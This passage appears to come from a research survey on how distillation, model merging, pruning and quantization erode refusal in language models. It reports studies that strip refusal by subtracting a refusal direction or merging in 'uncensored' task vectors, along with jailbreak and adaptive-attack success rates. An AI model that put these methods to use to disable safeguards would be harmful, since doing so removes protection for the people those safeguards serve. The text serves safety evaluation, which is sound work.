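A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in its training text, as in Masud and Shefa's experiment with pandas. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes their best-known experiment, in which a preference for owls passed from teacher to student through number sequences when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

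A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on the training prompts change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared distance from those outputs, its weights change by

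$$\Delta_S = \eta J^{\top} J \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, it has a different $J$ and this guarantee no longer holds. The calculation doesn't determine how much of any particular trait the student will inherit.

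König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much weakened refusal passes from teacher to student. They subtracted the refusal direction from a teacher's activations at several strengths and collected its answers to harmless prompts. They then trained students on those answers, starting each student from the teacher's original weights. The table shows attack success rates on 100 harmful requests.

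| Strength of subtraction | Llama-2 7B teacher | Llama-2 7B student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Qwen2.5 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

König and colleagues divide the student's increase by the teacher's to measure how much of the teacher's loss of refusals passed to the student. For Qwen at the highest strength, this gives $(60-6)/(92-4) \approx 0.61$, or 61%. The Llama students stayed safe until the teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, after which the share was 25% to 32%.

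Subtracting the effect of training on the unaltered teacher's answers rules out ordinary fine-tuning damage. But the training data were normal answers rather than numbers, so a more compliant tone might explain part of the effect. König and colleagues also did not test whether subtracting a random direction would have the same effect.

Later experiments qualify the condition that teacher and student must share starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred animal preferences between small models that differed in starting weights, training data and architecture. When students trained on number sequences, transfer was far stronger if teacher and student were the same model, but sharing a model gave no consistent advantage when students learned from probabilities. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen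 student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the trained adapters and usually faded when the system prompt changed between training and testing. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full training in a model with 160 million weights.

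More complex behavior can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher they had steered to cheat at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before training. So despite Lee's result, distillation may not filter out unwanted traits, especially ones active in the teacher rather than suppressed.

Hidden transfer could also improve safety. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students distilled on ordinary tasks from a harm-avoiding version of Qwen3-32B became more harm-avoiding themselves, though transfer from a Mistral teacher was weaker and less consistent. When a developer repairs a pruned model by distilling from the original, the teacher and student share an origin. Distilling on even harmless prompts might therefore restore some lost refusals, but none of these experiments tested that.

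## Merging: what happens to refusal when models are combined

Merging involves no further training, so nothing in the process restores refusals that the merged model has lost. Whether the model refuses depends on how the method combines the weights and on what each original model contributes.

### What merging does to the weights

Most methods work with task vectors. If a model with weights $\theta_i$ was fine-tuned from a starting model with weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$, its task vector is $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, write a merge as

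$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\tau_i)$$

where the coefficient $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each task vector to add, and $f$ is what the method does to the vector first.

Averaging and task arithmetic both leave the task vectors unchanged. Averaging gives each of $n$ models the coefficient $1/n$, while task arithmetic lets the person merging the models choose the coefficients.

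TIES sets the smallest changes in each vector to zero. For each weight, it then averages only the changes whose sign has the larger total magnitude. Suppose three models changed the same weight by +0.03, +0.02 and −0.04. The positive changes total 0.05, so TIES averages them to get +0.025 and discards the −0.04. If the −0.04 came from safety training, that part of the safety training is lost.

DARE drops a random share $p$ of the changes and divides the rest by $1-p$, which keeps each change the same on average. With $p = 0.9$, a change of 0.01 becomes 0.1 one time in ten and zero otherwise. People often combine DARE with TIES.

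The effect on refusal also depends on the starting model. If the merge starts from a pretrained model, the safety training is in one of the task vectors, and a coefficient below 1 weakens it. If the merge starts from an aligned chat model, the safety training stays at full strength unless a task vector counteracts it.

### Dilution and interference

Dilution happens when someone averages an aligned model with one that has had no safety training. In the earlier log-odds example, an inhibitor of strength 5 held back a push of 3 toward complying. If averaging scales the inhibitor to 60%, its strength falls to 3 and it only balances the push, so the probability of complying rises from 0.12 to 0.5.

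Real networks are nonlinear, so keeping 60% of a weight change may not keep 60% of its effect. If safety training had built both a detector of harmful requests and a later part that multiplies the detector's signal, scaling both to 60% would leave $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the inhibition, and the probability of complying would be 0.77.

Nor does it help much that the models are close together. Song and Zheng give a bound on the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of an average of two models:

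$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{avg}}) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\right) + \tfrac{c}{8}\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

Here $c$ is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss. The last term is small for models with similar weights, which is why merging can preserve skills. But if $\mathcal{L}$ measures the loss on refusals and one of the models never learned to refuse, the first term is large. The bound then guarantees only that the merged model's loss is no higher than about halfway between the losses of the two original models.

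Interference happens when a skill's task vector opposes the safety change. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, describe fine-tuning an aligned model as

$$\tau_{\text{actual}} = \tau_{\text{skill}} - \mu\,\tau_{\text{safe}}$$

where $\tau_{\text{safe}}$ is the change that made the model safe and $\mu$ is the share of it that fine-tuning undoes. If $\mu = 0.4$, adding the whole vector to the aligned model leaves 60% of the safety change, as in the dilution example. The remedies differ, though. Giving the aligned model more weight reduces dilution, whereas reducing interference means adding less of the skill or removing the part of its vector that opposes safety.

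### Mixing an aligned model with its pretrained version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruction-tuned models with their pretrained versions to make them less overconfident. They also ran the safety tests ToxiGen, which concerns toxic language, and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge. The table shows scores at several proportions of instruction-tuned weights.

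| Model and test | 0% (pretrained) | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 43.2 | 43.3 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, hazardous knowledge | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, following instructions | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, hard mathematics | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen (higher is safer) | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
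| Qwen2.5 7B, hazardous knowledge | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Adding 10% of the pretrained weights removed about two thirds of Gemma's improvement on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's, while Gemma's scores for following instructions and for mathematics fell by less than one point. ToxiGen does not measure refusal, so the drop does not show that either model refused less. Gemma's ToxiGen score also barely moved between 0% and 50%, which would be odd for a gradual change in behavior. The model may have been giving nearly the same answer to every question in that range.

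Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Their Qwen results don't fully support this, since several mixes scored slightly worse than the pretrained model on both safety tests. Their argument also leaves out usefulness. A 90% mix follows instructions far better than a pretrained model does, so if it had stopped refusing, it would be more helpful to someone with a harmful request.

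### Adding a skill to an aligned model

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) gave the first prominent warning that simply merging models trained for particular skills into an aligned model can make it less safe. To counter this, the team generated safety data and used it to optimize each merge. They measured safety by having a classifier judge responses to a fixed set of prompts.

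Ma, Shi and colleagues built SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark to test whether fixed prompts are enough. They made 120 merged models from three chat models, two task vectors, four merging methods and five coefficients. One task vector came from harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, and the other from a public "uncensored" version of each chat model, made by removing the model's refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates on 400 harmful requests for merges made with task arithmetic. An attack counted as successful only if two classifiers both flagged the response.

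| Chat model | Unmerged | Math, $\lambda=0.2$ | Math, $\lambda=0.6$ | Math, $\lambda=1$ | Uncensored, $\lambda=0.2$ | Uncensored, $\lambda=0.6$ | Uncensored, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 17.5% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 26.8% | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 50.7% | 59.0% | 65.2% |

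The mathematics merge did not raise attack success in Qwen or Llama, which refused most requests before merging. In Mistral, which refused only about half, it raised attack success as much as the uncensored merge did. Ma, Shi and colleagues conclude that any merge can erode weak alignment. Mistral's weaker initial alignment does not fully explain the difference, however. The same shift in log-odds that raised Mistral's attack success rate from 48% to 65% would have raised Qwen's from about 20% to 33%, but Qwen's rate fell.

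Merging Llama a fifth of the way toward its uncensored version raised attack success by only about one point, as one would expect of a model with some safety margin. At $\lambda=0.6$, Qwen's attack success rate had more than doubled, but it still scored 80% on grade-school mathematics. A model can therefore lose refusal without losing capability, although here the makers of the uncensored model had set out to remove refusal.

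The four merging methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other on Qwen and Llama, which Ma, Shi and colleagues take as evidence that the task vector matters more than the method. But each merge added only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicts between vectors to resolve, and task arithmetic at $\lambda=1$ just reproduces the fine-tuned model.

The merging method may matter more in other merges. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested merges meant to shorten the reasoning of an 8B DeepSeek model. The model responded safely to 71.5% of harmful requests before merging, 75.2% after averaging or task arithmetic, and 62.0% to 64.5% after TIES or DARE with TIES. The less safe merges also scored about 66% on a multilingual test, versus 41% for the original model, so they may simply have kept more of the other parent model.

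#### Models that only look equally safe

Ma, Shi and colleagues then used adaptive testing, in which the attack adjusts to the model. An automated search for text to add to each request raised attack success from 10% to 28% on a mathematics merge of Qwen ($\lambda=0.6$), but only from 6% to 12% on the same merge of Llama. They also tried a small set of well-known jailbreak wordings on 50 requests and, for each request, kept the response that looked least like a refusal. This simpler attack worked better, as the table shows for five chat models.

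| Chat model | Unmerged, plain requests | Unmerged, jailbreak wordings | Math merge, plain requests | Math merge, jailbreak wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | not reported | 8% | 22–24% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Gemma looked safest on plain requests, but jailbreak wordings worked on it in most cases. Phi-4-mini looked slightly less safe on plain requests, but its results hardly changed under attack. A low attack success rate on fixed prompts was therefore a poor guide to how well a merged model would resist jailbreaks.

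Most of this fragility was there before merging. Only the 14B Qwen model became noticeably easier to jailbreak after merging, with jailbreaks succeeding on eight more of the 50 requests. The results are stronger evidence about how to test merged models than about what merging does to them. Ma, Shi and colleagues had decided in advance to report a general gap between fixed and adaptive tests only if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap varied too much between models to meet that rule, so they report that results on one test do not predict results on the other.

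Some of the apparent safety gains were scoring artifacts. The improvement in Qwen and Llama after the mathematics merge came mostly from requests for copyrighted text. The classifiers flagged 21% of the responses to these requests, but none of them reproduced the text, according to the benchmark's official check. Leaving these requests out widened the gap between fixed and adaptive tests for Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 to 25 points, so the artifact does not explain that gap.

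#### Looking for interference in the weights

If interference works as Bhardwaj's equation describes, a harmful task vector should point partly against the safety change. Ma, Shi and colleagues estimated the safety change by subtracting an uncensored model from its aligned original, then measured how much of each task vector lay along the main directions of that difference. The share was about 0.1% for mathematics, code, medicine, finance and law, and 99% for the uncensored model. The 99% is unsurprising, because the directions were derived from the same kind of model.

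Removing those directions before merging worked almost perfectly in this case. The attack success rate on Qwen fell from 46% to 18%, with no loss in mathematical performance. But another uncensored model, made by fine-tuning, had an overlap of only 0.1% and still raised attack success from 20% to 47%, and removing the directions brought it down only to 45%. A harmless set of general instructions, with an overlap of 3.4%, raised the rate from 20% to 28%, and removing the directions did not help either. A task vector can evidently weaken refusal without opposing the safety change in any obvious way, so a small overlap does not show that a merge is safe.

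### Merging methods that protect refusal

Merging can also restore refusals. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned original reduces the safety lost in fine-tuning. This averaging dilutes the fine-tuning rather than the safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* reports that adding an alignment vector made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 safer with little or no loss of their specialist skills.

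Bhardwaj and colleagues' method, RESTA, restores safety lost in fine-tuning by adding a vector to the model's weights. They compute the vector by subtracting the weights of a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model from those of the aligned model itself. Subtracting the pretrained model's weights instead would capture helpfulness as well as safety. They then add half of the vector to the fine-tuned model. In Llama-2 7B Chat, this cut harmful responses from 18.6% to 5.1% after fine-tuning with adapters and from 9.2% to about 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The relative drop in task performance was roughly 2% to 3% with adapters and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

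SafeMERGE changes only the layers that seem to have drifted from safe behavior. For each layer, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, take the aligned weights minus the pretrained ones, $V$, and compare the fine-tuning change $\Delta W$ with its projection onto $V$:

$$\rho = \cos\left(\Delta W,\; C\,\Delta W\right), \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

If $\rho$ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, they mix that layer's change with one from an adapter trained on safe responses. They compared several methods on chat models fine-tuned for grade-school mathematics. The table shows the share of harmful responses on one of their safety tests, followed by accuracy in mathematics.

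| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen2.5-7B, math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 11.3% | 73.8% | 14.2% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 28.3% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 77.0% |
| RESTA | 11.9% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 56.3% |
| Merged with the original | 13.5% | 77.1% | 17.7% | 65.7% |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 78.5% | 10.1% | 78.4% |

RESTA did much worse here than in its own tests, erasing nearly all of Qwen's gains in mathematics. SafeMERGE did not measurably reduce performance and made both models safer than the originals. The restored layers can't explain all of that improvement, since they would at best return a model to its original safety. The adapter's additional safety training probably explains the rest.

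*LED-Merging* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to keep safety and skills in separate weights. For each task, it selects the weights that score highly for importance in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, using much the same score as Wei and colleagues. If a weight is selected for more than one task, the method discards the changes to it, so it keeps its pretrained value.

In a merge of Mistral's chat model with a mathematics model, this separation cut attack success from 63% to 16%. It also cut mathematics accuracy from 72.9% to 50.3%, almost the same as the chat model's 50.2% before merging. In Llama-3-8B, the merged model scored 49.9% in mathematics, compared with 81% and 79% for its parents. Ordinary merging methods also lost accuracy there, scoring 55% to 60%. These results do not support the claim by Ma, Liu and colleagues that their method preserves 95% of performance.

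The main results for RESTA, SafeMERGE and LED-Merging leave out over-refusal, so some of the safety gains may come from refusing harmless requests. Restoring refusals does not necessarily make a model harder to jailbreak. When Ma, Shi and colleagues applied a version of SafeMERGE to their uncensored Qwen merge, attack success on plain requests fell from 46% to about 17%, slightly below the original model's rate. Jailbreak wordings still worked 74% of the time, compared with 76% on the original model.

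## Does compression cost more safety than capability?

Pruning, quantization, distillation and merging can each remove refusals, but this alone doesn't show that refusal is especially fragile. A model that loses a fifth of its refusals and half of its mathematical ability has become worse overall. To show that compression reduces safety more than capability, a study has to measure both losses on the same compressed model and put them on comparable scales.

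### Comparing the two losses

Researchers usually report retention, which is the compressed model's score divided by the original's. Retention misleads when a broken model can still earn points. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* defines safety as the average of two rates, refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0.5, and so does one that produces only gibberish, because gibberish counts as an answer. The paper therefore also reports a corrected retention

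$$R = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - c}{s_{\text{before}} - c}$$

where $s$ is the score and $c$ is what a model without the ability would get. Removing a quarter of Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers lowered its safety score from 0.73 to about 0.58. That is a retention of 80% before correction and 37% after. General knowledge, where guessing earns 0.25, fell from 57% to 24% when corrected in the same way.

The four small models tested lost a lot of safety, but they lost more of their function calling and mathematics ability. Corrected safety retention was between 29% and 64%, while the models kept at most 7% of their original scores in function calling and mathematics.

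Averaging two rates can also hide a change in behavior. After pruning and healing without safety examples, the Qwen model refused about half as many unsafe prompts as before. But it also stopped refusing most harmless ones, so its score fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

### The first comparisons

*Decoding Compressed Trust*, one of two 2024 studies that began the systematic comparison, found quantized models generally safer than pruned ones. According to *Silent Alarm*, the study also found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness.

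*Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama-2 and a fine-tuned version under four pruning methods and three quantization methods. Quantization mostly preserved both ability and the models' levels of bias and toxicity. Pruning half the weights made the models much worse at predicting text, but they appeared less toxic. After heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity fell almost to zero because the output was no longer language. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, which don't depend on fluent writing, bias stayed the same or rose under most pruning methods.

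These results cover toxicity and bias rather than refusal, so they don't settle whether refusal is more fragile than capability. They do show how damaging a model can make it look safer.

Xu, Gupta and colleagues also compared a compressed large model with an uncompressed small one that needs about the same memory. An 8-bit model with 13 billion weights scored 55.6% on a test of truthfulness, compared with 32.3% for the 16-bit model with 7 billion weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, found a similar pattern in average scores across ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 63%, while four uncompressed models with 500 million weights or fewer scored 45% to 52%. A compressed model can therefore be less trustworthy than its original and still be the most trustworthy one that fits on a device.

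### UniComp and its composite score

Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, testing 17 compressed models. They calculated how much performance and how much safety each model had kept. The rank correlation between the two was −0.04, which means they had almost no relationship. Robustness and ethics tracked performance much more closely, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.90.

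A correlation near zero means that performance didn't predict how much safety a model had kept, not that safety fell more than performance. With only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45.

The safety score averages retention on three tests: resisting jailbreaks, refusing misuse, and handling harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows how these parts combine for some of the models. Higher scores are better.

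| Model | Reasoning kept | Safety kept | Jailbreaks | Misuse | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | | | 87.0 | 87.0 | 57.0 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 40% | 101% | 91.0 | 77.9 | 61.5 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 81% | 84% | 37.0 | 88.7 | 62.0 |
| Distilled, half the layers removed | 47% | 86% | 87.9 | 36.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | | | 87.0 | 91.0 | 54.0 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 79% | 77% | 35.0 | 85.9 | 51.5 |
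| AWQ, 4 bits | 95% | 93% | 77.9 | 89.4 | 49.5 |

After Wanda pruning, both models became somewhat less likely to refuse misuse, Llama by 9 points and Qwen by 5. This similarity doesn't show in their composite safety scores. Llama lost most of its reasoning, but its composite did not fall because gains on the other two tests canceled the drop in refusals. Qwen kept most of its reasoning, but its composite fell by almost a quarter, mostly because of the jailbreak test.

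The jailbreak scores are also the least reliable. The classifier that judged these responses agreed with a person on only 8 of 13 examples, compared with 13 of 13 for misuse. Some of the scores look wrong, because in tests with hundreds of prompts, exact values are unlikely to repeat this often by chance. Three compressed Qwen models have a jailbreak score of exactly 35.00, and 86.97 appears as the jailbreak score of both original models and as Llama's misuse score.

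Calculated separately for each test from the figures that von Rad and colleagues report, the rank correlation is about 0.8 for misuse and about −0.6 for each of the other two tests. The composite's correlation is −0.04 because these opposite trends cancel out. Direct refusal of misuse tracked performance closely across these models. It fell clearly more than average performance only in the two distilled Llama models, which each kept about 41% of their misuse refusals and about two thirds of their performance.

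That comparison may still make the pruned models look safer than they are, because a harmful-content classifier may count gibberish as safe. It is also unclear how much safety training the distilled models had. They lost about half of their instruction-following score, which suggests a general loss of chat training.

Composite scores cause similar problems elsewhere. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern, its ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%. But its fairness score rose from 36% to 72%, so the overall average fell by only about four points.

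### When quality holds up and refusal does not

Kadadekar provides the strongest evidence that compression can reduce refusal without a similar loss of answer quality. The study compared 51 combinations of model and number format, including the original models. The formats were seven GGUF levels, 4-bit AWQ and 4-bit GPTQ. In ten combinations, refusal fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while answer quality improved or fell by little more than two points.

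| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, about 3 bits | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |
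| Mistral 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ models are on this list. The two made from Qwen2.5 1.5B are excluded because they lost quality and refusal together. The GGUF files at four bits and above barely changed.

The table measures quality with BERTScore, which is a weak measure of capability because it compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer and doesn't test whether the model can still solve problems. Rounding is unlikely to have made Llama 3.2 1B more capable, so its eight-point rise may only mean that its answers became more like the references in length or style. The results show that someone who monitors text quality could miss a large loss of refusal, but they don't establish that the models kept their ability in mathematics or coding.

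The size of the losses is also uncertain. When a language model judged the responses, the largest change in refusal for any GPTQ model was 51 points rather than 68. The largest change for the 3-bit GGUF files was 8 points, which would remove Llama 3.2 1B from the list. But when a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 responses, the classification of all ten stayed the same. The choice of judge can't explain losses of 50 points or more.

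Kadadekar then looked inside 17 of the models for signs that would identify the dangerous ones. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original in every quantized model, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so it would still be 1 if rounding halved the distance that harmful requests move the activations along the refusal direction. Kadadekar did not measure that distance, so a weaker signal could explain the lost refusals. Damage to later parts of the model that act on the signal could also explain them.

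Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. This fits the idea that calibration neglects them, but the extra error was just as common in models that had kept their refusals. Models that had lost refusals began their remaining ones in more varied ways, and this simpler sign identified them better than any of the internal measurements.

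### Benchmarks where refusal mostly survives

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) tested nine chat models from six families, using a panel of six judge models to score about 322,000 responses. Quantizing to 4 bits with AWQ left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine models. The clearest loss of safety was in SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

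Where attack success did not rise, safety can't have fallen more than capability. Attack success could also have fallen because the models gave worse answers. Prasad and Pal found that temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was a greater risk than quantization. At high temperatures, vulnerable models often switched between refusing and complying with the same request, even when average attack success hardly changed. Quantization and temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

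*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) reports losses in both safety and capability. It tests safety with 1,067 difficult questions and capability by having the model find answers in supplied passages. The table includes QUIK, which keeps the most important values at higher precision, and QUIP# and AQLM, which round weights in groups instead of one at a time.

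| Model and method | Bits | Safe responses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 16 | 93.1% | 68.4% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 65.5% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 16 | 84.8% | 71.8% |
| AWQ | 4 | 83.1% | 70.8% |
| QUIK | 4 | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 79.5% | 69.8% |
| AQLM | 2 | 77.9% | 67.9% |

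QUIK fully preserved Llama's safety but damaged Mistral, which lost far more ability than safety. QUIP# cut Llama's share of safe responses by 9 points but its accuracy by less than 2. The safety loss looks more serious when reported as the share of unsafe responses, which more than doubled, from 6.9% to 15.6%.

People also rated some of the responses. The share they rated safe fell by about 12 points in a 2-bit QUIP# version of Llama, but only half of that drop came from unsafe responses. The rest came mostly from gibberish.

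Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran into the same problem with Qwen3-1.7B. At 4 bits, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 57% to 78%, but most of that rise came from incoherent responses that were counted as compliance. The share of incoherent responses to these requests rose from 3% to 42%, so coherent compliance can have risen by at most about four points, from 54% to 58%. The model's coding score also fell, from 41% to 9%.

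The larger model, Qwen3-4B, stayed coherent. At 4 bits, it complied with 19.0% of unsafe requests, up from 14.7%, and with 53.7% of requests to deceive someone, up from 42.7%. It followed precise instructions almost as well as before, but its success on ordinary requests from real users fell from 66.0% to 57.7%. Whether safety fell more than capability therefore depends on which pair of tests one compares. With only 300 prompts per test, the difference of about four points on unsafe requests could also be due to chance.

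### Why the results disagree

Quantization generally harms small models more, and the largest losses of refusal in Kadadekar's table come from small models. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, 4-bit rounding flipped the response of Llama 3.2 1B on 21 of 100 harmful prompts, but that of Llama 3.1 8B on only 6. Size alone doesn't determine the effect, though, since Gemma 2 2B flipped on 5 prompts and Mistral 7B on 18. Most of these benchmarks test safety only in models of up to about 8 billion weights, which are far smaller than the open models that companies now deploy.

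The strength of the original alignment explains part of the rest. SmolLM3's rise from 18.5% to 36.0% is an increase of about 0.9 in the log-odds of complying. The same increase would take a model that complies with 1% of requests only to 2.4%. Similar internal damage can therefore produce very different changes in compliance. Alignment strength can't explain everything either, since in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests AWQ reduced safe responses more in Llama-3.1-8B than in the less safe Mistral.

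The quantization method matters more than the number of bits. In Kadadekar's tests on Llama 3.2 1B, 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by more than 60 percentage points. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, 4-bit NF4 removed only 5 refusals in 100 prompts, and most of the responses that changed went from compliance to refusal. The studies used different prompts and ways of detecting refusals, but the gap is so large that the quantization methods probably contributed to it too.

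The calibration blind spot is one possible cause, since AWQ and GPTQ depend on calibration data, while NF4 does not and GGUF files can be made without it. But AWQ and GPTQ left the misuse refusals of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models almost intact in UniComp, so calibration can't be the whole explanation. Von Rad and colleagues found that calibrating on reasoning problems instead of web text raised a pruned Llama's score in grade-school mathematics from 37% to 55%, but they did not run the equivalent experiment for refusal.

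Measured refusal and compliance rates also depend on the judge. For one 4-bit Mistral model, Kadadekar found that the refusal rates from matching stock phrases and from a judge model differed by 65 points. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the uncompressed Qwen3-4B's compliance as 14.7% with one judge and setup and 35.9% with another. Comparing each compressed model with its original under the same judge removes some of this error, unless compression changes how the model words its answers. A judge with only two labels must also label gibberish as either safe or unsafe. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this by counting incoherent output separately from refusal and compliance. After NF4 quantization, only 1.9% of responses were incoherent.

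Multiple-choice safety tests can miss a loss of refusal. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal direction removed. It scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original, although its share of safe responses to open-ended questions had fallen from 93% to 63%. A model that helps with dangerous requests can still score well on the multiple-choice test because the test measures whether it knows what is dangerous.

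The choice of capability test can also reverse the answer. UniComp's distilled Qwen model kept 92% of its knowledge, 89% of its refusals of misuse and 57% of its reasoning, so refusal held up slightly worse than knowledge but much better than reasoning. Many early claims that compression preserves capability rest on knowledge tests or perplexity, and almost any other loss looks disproportionate when compared with those measures.

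### Which loss is larger for each operation

Pruning that is heavy enough to save much memory usually weakens capability at least as much as it weakens refusal. UniComp's misuse scores and the layer-removal experiments both support this, if capability includes reasoning. Disguised requests may be an exception, because Chhabra and Khalili's pruned Llama-3 became much easier to attack with adversarial suffixes while its accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Light pruning can make a model refuse more.

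Quantization to 8 bits rarely reduces safety or capability much. At 4 bits, most well-aligned models with 7 billion weights or more keep nearly all of both, with clear exceptions such as Llama with QUIP#. The best evidence that refusal declines disproportionately comes from models with 1 to 3 billion weights under AWQ and GPTQ, but it compares refusal with text quality, not problem-solving. At 2 or 3 bits, safety and capability often both decline, and which declines more depends on the model and the method. Results for compressing the key-value cache vary just as widely.

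Distillation is the operation most likely to reduce safety more than capability, especially when the training texts include no refusals. UniComp's distilled Llama models and the 70B student of DeepSeek-R1 both fit this pattern. But distillation can also make a student safer if the teacher reliably refuses.

For merging, the answer depends on which models are merged. None of these benchmarks includes merged models. In experiments by Ma, Shi and colleagues, merging Qwen with an uncensored model weakened its refusals but left it good at mathematics, while merging it with a mathematics model did not weaken its refusals.

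## How to test a compressed model

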